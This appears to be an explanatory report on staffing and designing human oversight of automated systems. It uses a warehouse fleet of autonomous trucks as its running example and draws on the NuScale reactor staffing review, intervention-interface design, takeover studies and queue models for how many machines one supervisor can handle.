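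A few weeks before the workshop, participants answered a survey about how they expected the AI to affect jobs and production. The organisers used the answers to fill a shared online board with first ideas. In the workshop, participants edited "user stories", short statements of what a particular kind of user needs, and linked them to the parts of the system that would meet those needs. They then considered four ways to divide the work: the AI replaces people in a task, the AI helps people, people help the AI, or both do the task together. For each use of AI, they discussed the effects on jobs and output and proposed criteria for success.

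The Philips workshop produced the most detailed published results. It began with 33 user stories and ended with 121, including modified ones, while the number of system components rose from 34 to 67. Waschull and Emmanouilidis say the method succeeded in getting people to consider human factors early. The counts show how much the participants produced, but not whether the new stories were right or the finished systems were better to work with. The workshop had no comparison group, and the team planned to test working components at later workshops.

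The participants came from technology companies, manufacturers, research institutions, and legal and ethics teams. Waschull and Emmanouilidis do not list shop-floor operators among them, although the manufacturers may have brought some. If none took part, other people wrote the operators' stories.

That would be a serious gap, because people rarely do a job exactly as the procedure describes it. Safety researchers call the job as described "work as imagined" and the job as people actually do it "work as done". In the warehouse, a designer may imagine that handling a request starts when the supervisor opens it and ends when the truck moves. A supervisor could explain that they often phone a colleague first and keep a paper list of trucks that brake late. They could add that unreadable labels arrive in batches after one supplier's delivery. The phone calls alone could push the time per request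 above the assumed 2 minutes. The warehouse should report the late braking to the manufacturer.

Workers may keep quiet about shortcuts if a manager is in the room. Guillen and Teodoro recommend involving workers in development and note that employers have more power and information than workers do. The warehouse could hold some sessions without managers and ask supervisors to show an ordinary hour at the desk, which would reveal more than a list of needs. Supervisors know the present job well but can only guess how they will behave when the trucks call them twice a shift instead of 20 times.

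### Trials before use

A simulator trial can show how supervisors behave if the participants resemble the people who will do the job. Engineers who designed the screen would be poor participants because they already know where to look. The warehouse should run the trial with both new and experienced supervisors, the full number of trucks and the usual mix of requests.

Rare failures are harder to test, because people who know they are in a trial expect something to go wrong. A tester can reduce this problem by hiding a few faults in a long session. In the four-hour trial, the tester would scatter the 20 damaged pallets among a few hundred ordinary requests. The tester could also freeze one truck's position on the map, which is more confusing than a blank screen because the rest of the display looks normal. Supervisors should rate their workload during the session as well as at the end.

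### Twelve reactors and three operators

NuScale, an American company that designs small nuclear reactors, had to show that a few people could run a power plant with up to 12 reactor modules from one control room. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no staffing rule for such a plant. In a footnote to its rules, it suggested six licensed operators for a plant with three reactors.

NuScale first proposed six operators for all 12 modules. According to NEI Magazine, two crews each completed three difficult simulator scenarios over two weeks in August 2016, and the NRC audited one of those weeks. The company then decided to try a crew of three.

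NuScale's *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020) describes the second trial, from May 2019. Two three-person crews each worked through three new high-workload scenarios. The operators had taken part in an earlier test of the control room and practised again before the trial, but held no active licences. Four observers who had not worked on the design watched each run. To keep the scenarios secret, NuScale stored the files on a single computer and ran each scenario with both crews on the same day. A separate crew of company staff had already tried the scenarios to find problems with the test.

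The pass criteria were mostly about time, such as requiring a crew to recognise and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the fault. NuScale used NASA-TLX ratings and questions about the state of the plant only to find weaknesses, so a high workload score led to further investigation instead of automatic failure. Both crews met every criterion. NuScale reports that workload was moderate to low in every scenario, but it removed the scores from the public version, so outsiders cannot check how close any operator came to overload.

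The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the NRC's independent advisers, found the crew of three adequate. The committee relied on the plant's design as well as the trial. Operators can easily shut down a module and leave it to cool by itself, and none of the accidents the design must withstand requires them to act within 72 hours. A warehouse supervisor may have only seconds before a load falls, so the success of three operators with 12 reactors doesn't show how many trucks one person can supervise.

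The committee also had reservations. The plan removed the shift technical advisor, an engineer US plants had been required to have since the Three Mile Island accident, and the committee recommended extra engineering expertise while the first plant starts up. It warned that operators might become overconfident in the computer-driven controls, and wanted drills in which the controls partly fail in confusing ways. Any company that builds the plant must also show that the real control room keeps the display features the crews used in the simulator.

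The NRC's staff accepted the plan a few days later. *Final Safety Evaluation for NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan Topical Report* (Tesfaye, 2021) limits the approval to the conditions in the evaluation. During the review, the staff had asked NuScale to state in its staffing table how many reactors the crew size covered. Without that operating condition, a reader could have applied the crew size to any plant.

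Six runs without a failure are too few to show that failures are rare. If each run were an independent test and the true chance of failure were *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, six clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%, and a company would need 59 clean runs to show that the rate is below 5%. NuScale's case is stronger than this calculation suggests, because the scenarios were unusually hard and the crews finished the required tasks with time to spare. The same arithmetic applies to the warehouse's test with 20 damaged pallets, which can expose a bad design but is too small to show that the error rate is low.

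The staffing trial also concentrated on busy periods over a few days, so it could not show how three people would cope with months of quiet shifts, when over-confidence is more likely to develop. NuScale's later design has at most six modules, and the *Human Factors Engineering Staffing and Qualification Results Summary Report* (2022) keeps the minimum crew of three, relying on work done for the 12-module design. Having fewer modules should reduce the work in an emergency, but it does not make quiet shifts easier.

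### Can simulated users replace a trial?

Trials take supervisors away from their work, so a company may want to use AI agents in their place. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris et al., 2026) tested whether agents can predict how people will rate a task's workload.

The researchers recruited 162 people, 54 for each of three computer tasks: writing an email from an attachment, buying items on a website, and solving a mystery with a chatbot. Each person did an ordinary version of their task, one in which the task itself was more complex, and one with a needless burden, such as item names that appeared only when the pointer was over them. An agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same tasks. It did best when the researchers told it to imagine being a human and had it carry out the task before rating it.

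The agent's average ratings then rose and fell with people's, with a correlation of up to 0.83 out of a possible 1. This includes differences between the six scales, so part of the correlation came simply from the agent rating chatbot use as more mentally than physically demanding. Its absolute scores could be far off. For the ordinary email task, people's ratings averaged 48 out of 100 and the agent's averaged less than 10. Adjusting the agent's scores to match human ratings could correct much of the error, but a company would need ratings from people to do this.

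The agent also disagreed with people about which kind of difficulty was worse. People found the website with the needless burdens harder than the more complex one, but the agent, which had overlooked the hidden item names, rated the more complex one harder. It reversed people's order on the email task too, though their preference there was weak. Two other AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5, showed the same reversal on that task.

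Kuo and colleagues suggest using agents to improve a design before people test it, not as a replacement for testing with people. They warn against relying on agents to choose between two different changes. The warehouse's manufacturer could use an agent to find an obviously clumsy screen, but should not use one to show that a supervisor can cope with a fleet. Agents do not get tired, and none of the study's tasks involved watching for rare events or working an eight-hour shift.

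### Checks in service

Strain can build up over months, so a trial that lasts hours may miss it. The NRC's human-factors reviews include monitoring human performance after a plant opens. The warehouse can do the same, mostly with figures it already has.

| Check | What a rise may mean | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a supervisor opens a request | Too many trucks per supervisor | Supervisors may open requests quickly and deal with them later |
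| Missed requests, including those left for the next shift | Supervisors are dropping work | The software may close old requests by itself |
| Overtime | Staffing does not cover the work | People may catch up during breaks instead |
| Sick leave | Strain has built up | The team is small, and some people come to work ill |

The site should record these figures for a few months before it introduces the trucks or changes the fleet, so that it has a baseline. Response times can reveal a problem on the same day, but sick leave takes much longer and is a crude measure. In a team of 12, one person off with a broken leg raises absence by about eight percentage points. Sick leave records are also sensitive health information, so managers should look at them only for the whole team and over a long period, and treat a rise as a reason to talk to supervisors, not as proof that the job is harmful.

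Each check also needs a follow-up action. For example, if the typical response time doubles from one month to the next, the site could be required to repeat the simulator trial within two weeks.

### How a good requirement goes wrong

Once a measure has consequences, people have a reason to improve the figure without improving the work. A site manager who must keep utilisation below 70% can add a supervisor, but pressing the existing ones to close requests faster is cheaper. If they stop looking at the camera view and take 1 minute per request instead of 2, utilisation falls by about half while the risk rises. This is why the warehouse requirement includes damaged pallets as well as a time limit. The site should keep planting a few damaged pallets on the simulator or in ordinary shifts, and should not pay bonuses for low utilisation.

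A threshold borrowed from other kinds of work can be unsuitable in ways that are easy to miss. The 70% rule of thumb comes from jobs with different screens, interruptions and consequences. Kuo and colleagues note that there is no universal threshold at which workload exceeds what people can handle. A warehouse can find out whether 70% suits its own supervisors by running trials at 50%, 70% and 90% and comparing how many damaged pallets the supervisors catch and how they rate the work. If they miss more damaged pallets at 70% than at 50%, the limit is too high.

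A software update can also invalidate an old trial result. Suppose a new version lets the trucks solve simple label problems by themselves. Each truck now runs for 40 minutes instead of 20 before it needs help, so the number of requests falls by about half. But the remaining requests are the difficult ones, and take 5 minutes instead of 2. Each truck therefore needs 5 minutes of attention in every 45, up from 2 in every 22, which raises the supervisor's load by more than a fifth.

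The purchase contract should require the manufacturer to give notice of any change that could affect how often trucks call for help or how long a request takes, even if the manufacturer considers the change minor in engineering terms. The site can then try the new version on the simulator and keep the old one running until the supervisors have passed with the new one.

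## Giving the operator the means and the time to intervene

Supervisors who pass a simulator trial can still be too late in the warehouse if a truck's problem causes harm or loss before they can deal with it. The time budget is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which intervention still helps. Within that time, somebody has to notice the problem and become free to deal with it, then understand it, decide what to do and act:

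notice + wait + understand + decide + act ≤ time budget

An operator may have hours to intervene, as when grid software looks a day ahead, or less than a second, as when a technician's hand is in a cobot's path. The action also has to take effect within that time. In one scenario in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a simulated plant loses its main nitrogen supply and the operator has to switch to a backup. The backup starts slowly, so an operator who switches at the last moment is too late.

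### Three minutes to wait

In the warehouse, a stalled truck holds up the trucks behind it, and after 5 minutes production stops for lack of pallets. The truck sends a request for help as soon as it stops, so detecting the problem takes almost no time. The supervisor needs 2 minutes to understand the problem, decide and act, so the request can wait up to 3 minutes. If the manufacturer programmed the truck to spend a minute trying to get past the obstacle before sending the request, it could wait only 2 minutes.

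Limiting the average wait would not protect production. Suppose nine requests out of ten wait 1 minute and the tenth waits 12. The average is 2.1 minutes, which is below 3 minutes, but one stalled truck in ten blocks production for 9 minutes. With enough supervisors to keep up, the fleet sends about 500 requests in an eight-hour shift, so production would stop about 50 times.

The requirement should therefore bind a high percentile, such as the time within which 95% of cases finish. It should also cover the whole period from stop to restart, because a request that takes 4 minutes to handle can wait only 1. It could read:

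The site manager must ensure that, in each shift, at least 95% of stalled trucks are moving again within 5 minutes, measured from the fleet log. If a shift misses this target, the manager must add a supervisor or run fewer trucks, starting with the next shift.

At 95%, about 25 trucks a shift could still block production. The employer may accept that, or pay for 99%, which allows about five.

If the danger is to people, it makes more sense to compare worst cases. Brabazon and Conlin (2001) set out a method for this, written for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*. The assessor asks for the longest time the control room operator is ever away from the desk and the shortest time in which a fault can become unrecoverable. If the operator could be away for longer than the fault allows, the assessor asks how an alarm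 would reach them, and fails the arrangement if it couldn't. The assessor also asks what happens if the operator is detained or falls over. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* later extended the method to automated plant.

Designers can also give operators more time by raising the alarm earlier. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* advises companies to set alarm levels so that operators can finish their response before the plant's condition escalates. But earlier alarms include more false ones, and each false alarm adds to the operator's queue.

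### Hazards too fast for a person

The leaning load in the warehouse falls within seconds, which is too little time for a supervisor to intervene. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) timed one part of such an intervention. An operator took over an industrial robot and tightened bolts through a haptic device, a hand control that lets the user feel resistance. Getting from stopping the robot to controlling it effectively took 3 to 10 seconds, even though the operator knew the takeover was coming and had nothing else to do. Pressing a stop button is quicker than taking over, but the truck supervisor would still have to notice the load first.

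People are unreliable as a last defence even when they have more time. HSE says operator action typically fails on one in 10 demands, and on one in 100 at best. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper by the safety consultancy exida, also assumes a 90% success rate, but only if operators have clear indications, training and more than 20 minutes, and somebody is always monitoring the process. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) questions whether a designer could ever confidently assume one failure in 100, because nobody can calculate human performance, only estimate it.

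*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's HSE, allows a company to claim that an alarm and the operator's response to it reduce a risk by a factor of 10 at most. A company that claims more must treat the alarm, the operator and the equipment as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a much stricter standard.

Suppose a truck carries a leaning load past somebody ten times a year. If the supervisor were the only barrier and failed one time in ten, one load a year would fall near a person. That failure rate is optimistic, because the supervisor has seconds to act instead of 20 minutes and gets no alarm. The safety plan should rely on a load sensor or closed aisles instead. If the sensor stops the truck, the supervisor has time to decide what to do with it.

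*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) makes a similar distinction, citing a study in which automation seemed better for handling a time-critical failure and a person seemed better in most other cases.

### Grades of intervention

When operators have time to act, they need more than a stop button. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of emergency braking in lorries. The system may brake against the driver's wishes when a car joins the motorway just in front. Some drivers therefore switch it off before junctions and forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends emergency braking for a set time, after which the system comes back on with a notification to the driver.

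Herrmann calls a system "intervenable" if its interface combines what a person needs to observe and do to change the system's behaviour temporarily. The automation stays active in the background and resumes after the intervention. A permanent change is reconfiguration, which Herrmann would consider when people keep making the same intervention. For example, if supervisors reroute trucks around the same pillar every morning, someone should correct the map.

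The truck supervisor could use several grades of intervention:

| Grade | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hold one truck while a colleague frees a pallet | The supervisor confirms that the aisle is empty |
| Stop | Halt every truck in one zone | A check of each truck before it restarts |
| Correct one output | Reject the route planned for one pallet | The truck delivers the pallet |
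| Change a limit | Lower the speed in an aisle with a wet floor | A set time, or a report that the floor is dry |
| Take over | Drive a truck around an obstacle | The supervisor hands the truck back |

Because EU law restricts what the supervisory function may do, the manufacturer may have to put some of these controls in the fleet-planning software. That software must also not undo the supervisor's decisions, for example by assigning a route again ten seconds after the supervisor rejects it. *Human-controllable AI* makes the general point that a design undermines meaningful control if it stops human decisions from taking effect.

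Other jobs need different grades of intervention. A product inspector mostly corrects single outputs, though someone at the factory should also be able to change the score below which the model rejects a part. GridOptions, the tool that Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe, only advises grid operators, so they have nothing to take over and plan without it if it fails.

Herrmann ranks six kinds of intervention by the mental effort they take. Interrupting the automation is easiest. Detailed manual control comes next, because people can often rely on routine. Changing data or limits is harder because they have to anticipate the effects. The hardest interventions are experiments, changes that take effect in the future, and changes that affect several processes at once. The ranking reflects how much planning an intervention needs, but not how much attention it takes to carry out. Driving one truck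 remotely may need little planning, but the supervisor cannot watch the other 23 while doing it. Changing a speed limit needs more thought, but then works without further attention.

For the interface, Herrmann sets out requirements that a designer can use as a checklist:

- People can see whether to intervene and what the effects may be, without having to remember the system's earlier state.
- Everyone affected can tell when an intervention begins and ends, and who controls what.
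- The controls are as easy to reach and use as an emergency stop.
- People can quickly end an intervention and, if necessary, undo its effects.
- The system records each intervention, and people can add their reasons.
- People can choose among the grades that suit the work.
- They can act separately on what the machine senses, what it decides and what it does.

Herrmann says that no empirical studies have derived such requirements. They come from general rules of interface design and from reasoning about how people and organisations use technology. The six levels of effort also come from theory. Herrmann found individual features, such as the party mode on a heating system, but no complete intervention interface to test. Herrmann also notes that laboratory studies are difficult because the situations in which people intervene are rare and hard to reproduce.

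A designer should therefore test each requirement before relying on it, especially the requirement that automation resume by itself. Automatic resumption works well for the lorry's brakes, because the dangerous mistake is to leave them off. It would be dangerous for a truck that a supervisor has paused to protect a colleague in the aisle. If the colleague needs 6 minutes and the pause lasts 5, the truck starts moving towards them. An intervention that suspends a protection should expire automatically, while one that adds a protection should last until somebody confirms that it is no longer needed.

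### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a chemical plant may not make it safer the way stopping a truck usually does. A continuous process depends on steady flows, temperatures and pressures. After a sudden stop, material left in the vessels and pipes can keep reacting, overheat or solidify, and staff then have to restart the plant through conditions they rarely see.

*CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns*, a digest from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), cites an industry estimate, based on data from the early 1990s, that safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. It also cites a 2010 study of refineries in which half of all incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. An earlier bulletin, CSB (2005), explains that many automatic systems run under manual control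 during startup while staff do many things at once. Of the 38 significant incidents the board had investigated since 1998, three occurred during the startup of continuous processes, and these killed 22 people. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' newsletter *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) adds that staff may be tired from long hours during the shutdown and have little experience of starting up, because continuous plants seldom do it.

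A plant that has stopped can be dangerous too. In 2002, a distillation column exploded at First Chemical Corporation in Mississippi, five weeks after staff had shut it down. They thought they had isolated it, but steam leaking through manual valves kept heating 1,200 gallons of chemicals left inside. The chemicals decomposed and set off a runaway reaction that injured three workers. The CSB recommends that companies keep monitoring the temperature and pressure of equipment on standby.

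In the warehouse, the main drawback of a full stop is lost time. If the supervisor halts all 24 trucks and needs 2 minutes to check and release each one, the last truck starts 48 minutes later. Herrmann points out that people avoid an emergency stop when the restart is slow. A button that stops only the trucks in one zone would make it easier for the supervisor to intervene when unsure. It would also leave fewer trucks standing with raised loads or blocking fire exits.

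### If nobody responds

The supervisor may be busy, ill or in another room, so the system needs a fallback state that it can reach on its own. Stopping is not always an adequate fallback, since a ship that cuts its engines drifts. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes software for autonomous ships that chooses a fallback manoeuvre from several possible paths and shows it to the operator, who can override it.

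A chemical process might fall back to a lower production rate instead of shutting down, as long as it can run at that rate safely and automatically. A warehouse truck that gets no answer within 3 minutes could back into the nearest free bay and lower its load to the floor if its sensors show that the way is clear. Otherwise, it should stay where it is. In either case, its protective devices should stay on, the planner should route other trucks around it, and the system should call a second person. The truck should not resume its job until someone releases it.

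The state also has to remain safe until someone comes, which may not be until the next morning. The tester checks this by leaving a request unanswered for a whole shift, with the battery low and a heavy load on the forks. The system fails if the truck moves off by itself, loses power to its protective devices or stops reporting its position.

### Taking over and handing back

People who take over from automation start at a disadvantage. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured this disadvantage with 204 students in an air traffic control simulation. The students had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts itself. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student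 decided whether to act. Over three half-hour scenarios, the automation handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six without warning.

When automation that normally resolved conflicts missed one, the students using it took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the conflict than students who made their own decisions. The students using the automation did not miss significantly more of these conflicts, and they raised fewer false alarms.

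With the two groups combined, students resolved fewer of these conflicts when their workload or fatigue rose. For each point that students rated their workload above their own average, on a scale from 1 to 10, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict of this kind. The figure for fatigue was 1.4, but a separate analysis of the students whose automation resolved conflicts found no effect of fatigue. These results are less certain than the finding on delay, because an earlier experiment led by Griffiths found no effect of workload, and this experiment did not reproduce its findings on fatigue and trust. An employer should therefore not use a single fatigue rating to decide who is fit to take over.

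The participants were students, not controllers, and they encountered a failure about every 15 minutes. A truck supervisor who encounters an unreported error once a month may well do worse. Twelve seconds would hardly matter for a request that can wait 3 minutes, but would use up all the time available to respond to a leaning load.

A good display can help a supervisor catch up faster. *Foundation models on the bridge* includes a five-session study of what operators needed between the alert and their override. The analysis used Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Five sessions are too few to show that a display works, but the levels are useful for planning one.

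When a supervisor opens a request, the screen should show the truck, its load and anyone nearby. It should give the reason for the stop in terms of the job, such as "label unreadable" or "object in aisle", and list what the truck has already tried. It should also show what the truck will do if nobody answers, and when. It doesn't need to show the model's internal calculations, which are of no use to a supervisor with 2 minutes. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 articles and found that end users need information about an AI's results and behaviour, whereas developers need information about its internal operations.

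The screen must also show what the camera misses. In the bolting trials, the operator completed 19 of 20 tightening tasks, but in the other the robot collided with itself and the operator did not notice. Similarly, a supervisor who steers a truck using its front camera could swing its rear into a rack.

Handing control back to the automation needs as much care as taking it. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) had six operators take over laboratory robots after simulated faults, in 86 trials that compared two methods of remote control. In one type of fault, the robot stopped halfway through moving a glass vial. The operator had to finish the move and leave the robot in a position where the automation could continue. A truck supervisor who drives around a pallet and leaves the truck at an odd angle may get another request for help within a minute.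 Before the truck's software accepts control, it should confirm that it has the truck's position, load and next job. Until then, the screen should show that the supervisor is still driving.

### Permission, practice and a second person

Supervisors also need to know that they may use the controls. The requirement that employers never penalise a stop made in good faith protects them afterwards, but they may still hesitate if they must justify every stop. Herrmann expects many employees to reject an AI's result only if their organisation protects or even encourages such decisions. Brabazon and Conlin's method includes a separate rating for how willing staff are to start recovering from a major hazard.

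According to UKOPA (2025), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, staff at high-reliability organisations are very likely to stop and investigate when something does not seem right, so these organisations accept many more false alarms than is common in the process industries. A warehouse that wants the same behaviour has to allow for unnecessary stops in its production targets. If the log shows that every stop in the past year was necessary, supervisors are probably waiting until they are certain to intervene. The tester can stage a slightly crooked load on a busy shift, watch whether the supervisor stops the truck, and then check what the manager says about the lost time.

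Operators should mainly practise tasks that rarely come up in ordinary shifts. HSE advises that training for upsets and emergencies may need to be more rigorous than training for daily operation, because these events are less frequent. Brabazon and Conlin rate sites highly if all operators regularly rehearse major hazards on a simulator or in a tabletop exercise. They also look for a minimum number of hours a month at the controls for anyone who covers for the regular operator. This minimum is easy to overlook in the warehouse, where the person covering breaks may be a shift manager who last drove a truck remotely a year ago. The employer could require everyone on the rota, including relief staff, to complete a remote takeover and a zone restart every month.

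A supervisor dealing with a serious problem also needs someone to call. Brabazon and Conlin require helpers to be available in time, and want other people to take over distracting jobs such as calling the emergency services. The helper's journey counts towards the time budget. If a colleague needs 4 minutes to walk to a stalled truck, they cannot free it within 5 minutes unless the supervisor calls them almost at once. The tester should call the helper without warning at the hour when the fewest people are on site, and time how long the helper takes to be ready.

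## Limiting how much one supervisor must handle

A stalled truck can wait 3 minutes for the supervisor before production is at risk. Whether it waits longer depends largely on how many other trucks the same person supervises, so the employer needs to work out a limit on trucks per supervisor before deciding on staffing.

### How many machines one person can keep running

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines that one person can in theory keep running. It depends on the running time, which is how long a machine works before it needs help, and the handling time, which is how long the person takes to help it:

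fan-out = running time ÷ handling time + 1

For the warehouse, this gives 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11 trucks. After helping one truck, the supervisor has 20 minutes before it needs help again, which is enough time to help ten others.

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed fan-out as one way to measure how much of a person's attention a robot takes up. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) used a version without the "plus one", which would give 10 for the warehouse. The two results are compatible because Olsen and Wood count the robots that are active at any moment, and the eleventh truck is standing still while the supervisor helps it.

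Both times are harder to measure than they look. Olsen and Wood first left simulated robots alone and timed how long each one kept making progress. These times were consistently too high because people did not leave the robots alone for that long. They stepped in when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave robots short tasks because they did not trust them with long ones. If the manufacturer's figure of 20 minutes comes from unattended trucks, it may be too high for the same reason, and the site should use a figure from its own log instead.

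Handling time also includes the work an operator does before entering a command. Olsen and Wood list checking all the robots and choosing one, remembering what that robot was doing, and working out a solution. They expect handling time to grow with the number of robots, since the operator has more to check and remember. If a larger fleet added half a minute to each request, the warehouse's fan-out would drop from 11 to 9.

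### When several trucks call at once

The fan-out formula also assumes that each truck needs help just as the supervisor finishes with another. In practice, three trucks may stop within a minute and then none for the next ten minutes.

A simple queue model shows how much this matters. Suppose a running truck is equally likely to stop in any minute, however long it has been running, and the time still needed for a request does not depend on how long the supervisor has already spent on it. Statisticians call such times exponential. Trucks run for an average of 20 minutes before stopping, and requests take an average of 2 minutes to handle, so the ratio of handling time to running time, *r*, is 2/20 = 0.1.

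Let p(*k*) be the share of time in which exactly *k* of the supervisor's *N* trucks are stopped. Over a long period, the number of stopped trucks must go up from *k* to *k* + 1 as often as it comes back down. It goes up when one of the *N* − *k* running trucks stops, which each does once every 20 minutes on average. It comes down when the supervisor finishes a request, which takes 2 minutes on average. Therefore:

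p(*k* + 1) = (*N* − *k*) × *r* × p(*k*)

Every share is thus a multiple of p(0), the share of time in which no truck needs help. The shares must add up to 1, so p(0) equals 1 divided by the sum of those multiples. Call this sum S(*N*):

S(*N*) = 1 + *N* *r* + *N*(*N* − 1) *r*² + …

Every term after the 1 contains *N* *r*, and taking it out leaves the same sum for one truck fewer. This makes S(*N*) easy to calculate one truck at a time:

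S(0) = 1
S(*N*) = 1 + *N* × *r* × S(*N* − 1)

S(1) is 1.1, S(2) is 1 + 2 × 0.1 × 1.1 = 1.22, and S(8) is about 2.96. The supervisor is free only when no truck is stopped, so utilisation is 1 − 1/S(*N*), or 66% with 8 trucks. Over time the supervisor restarts trucks as often as they stop, so the average number of running trucks is utilisation divided by *r*.

With 8 trucks, an average of 6.6 are running and 1.4 are stopped. The supervisor clears a request about every 3 minutes, so each stop lasts about 4.2 minutes on average (1.4 × 3). Handling takes 2 of those minutes, and the truck spends the other 2.2 waiting for the supervisor.

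| Trucks per supervisor | Supervisor busy | Trucks running | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 5.2 | 1.3 minutes |
| 8 | 66% | 6.6 | 2.2 minutes |
| 9 | 73% | 7.3 | 2.8 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 8.4 | 4.3 minutes |
| 24 | nearly 100% | 10.0 | 26 minutes |

A ceiling of 70% on utilisation therefore allows 8 trucks. At the theoretical fan-out of 11, only 8.4 trucks are running instead of 10, and the average request waits longer than the 3 minutes available. Increasing the supervisor's load from 11 trucks to all 24 would add fewer than two to the number running and leave 14 standing in the aisles.

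Even 8 trucks may be too many for production, because some waits are long even though the average is 2.2 minutes. In this model, 27% of requests wait more than 3 minutes. That figure is probably too high, because the model's exponential times include a few very long requests, while most real requests may take close to 2 minutes. Even so, the site would be unlikely to meet its target of having 95% of stalled trucks moving again within 5 minutes. The employer has to meet whichever limit is stricter, the ceiling on utilisation or the target for response time.

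If three supervisors shared a single queue of requests from all 24 trucks, instead of handling 8 trucks each, the average wait would fall from 2.2 minutes to 0.7, and only 7% of requests would wait more than 3 minutes. Each supervisor would be busy about 70% of the time, slightly more than before, because more trucks would be running and so there would be more stops. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found signs of a similar benefit in an experiment and a simulation with several operators. Their results suggest that operators who coordinate may have spare capacity, and that people may be more effective when they work below their maximum.

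With a shared queue, though, supervisors don't get to know particular trucks. A supervisor who handles the same 8 trucks all shift learns that truck 5 has been braking late, but one who sees it twice a day may not. The warehouse could assign 8 trucks to each supervisor and offer any request that has waited a minute to any free colleague.

The model also treats stops as independent, which is often untrue. A delivery of badly printed labels can stop five trucks at almost the same time. If the supervisor needs 2 minutes for each, the last truck waits 8 minutes, even on a day when the supervisor is busy less than half the time. A simulator trial should therefore include a few such bursts as well as requests spread out at random.

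### Problems that nobody has noticed

In the queue model, the supervisor knows about every stopped truck. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested what happens when supervisors can overlook a problem. They had 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, supervise four simulated armed drones in two half-hour sessions. Each participant used one of four versions of the software, ranging from a plain table of times to automation that armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

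Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, but an average of 264 seconds when the participant had not realised they needed attention. The second kind of wait made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting to the fan-out formula:

fan-out = running time ÷ (handling time + waiting time) + 1

If the warehouse's trucks spent an average of 2 minutes waiting, for whatever reason, one supervisor could handle 6 trucks instead of 11. In the drone simulation, correcting for waiting time cut predicted capacity by 36% to 67%. The cut was smallest for the most automated version, but even there people overlooked enough to lose about a third of their theoretical capacity.

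The worst results came from a version designed to prevent overload. It highlighted busy periods in the next 15 minutes and recommended changes to the schedule. Participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed drones that already needed attention. Only three people used each version, so this result is only suggestive, but it may be a reason for warehouses to be cautious about giving supervisors a forecast of their own queue.

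A stalled truck sends a request, so it is harder to overlook than a drone circling in the wrong place. The correction matters more for trucks that are in trouble but have not sent a request, such as the one with the leaning load. Calculations based on the request log will not include these trucks.

### Where the 70% ceiling comes from

The 70% figure appears often in this field. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, a 2011 conference paper by Lee, Kolling and Lewis, describes where it comes from. In 1978, Schmidt modelled the work of air traffic controllers as a queue and found that delays rose steeply as controllers went from 65% to 75% busy. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain reported a similar threshold in a simulation of cruise missiles, and a later drone study led by Cummings found it again.

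In the missile simulation, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, redirecting them in flight to new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance falls markedly once people are busy more than 70% of the time, and suggested that this figure might help set staffing levels in other jobs.

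Schmidt's result may have little to do with the limits of the human mind, because delays rise steeply in any busy queue. For an endless stream of requests with exponential times, the average wait is:

average wait = handling time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

If each request takes 2 minutes to handle, the average wait is 3.7 minutes at 65% utilisation, 6 minutes at 75% and 18 minutes at 90%, even if the supervisor never tires or makes a mistake. The wait rises smoothly with utilisation, with no sudden jump at 70%. An employer can calculate this effect for its own site, as in the table above, and needs experiments only to find out whether people also work less well when they are busy.

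Errors seem to rise with utilisation, but perhaps gradually. Lee and colleagues had 28 students set the speed of aircraft in a simplified air traffic task and compared error rates at utilisation levels from about 33% to 90%. Errors rose in a roughly straight line, with no jump at 70%. The fitted line gives an error rate of about 30% at 50% utilisation, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. However, utilisation was lowest just after a break and rose the longer a student worked, so the extra errors may have come from the time since the last break.

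Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, also found that performance depends on how busy people are. In their simulation with 74 participants, higher utilisation went with longer delays caused by inefficient attention. A supervisor close to the limit has more trucks to attend to and may therefore also be slower to notice when one needs attention.

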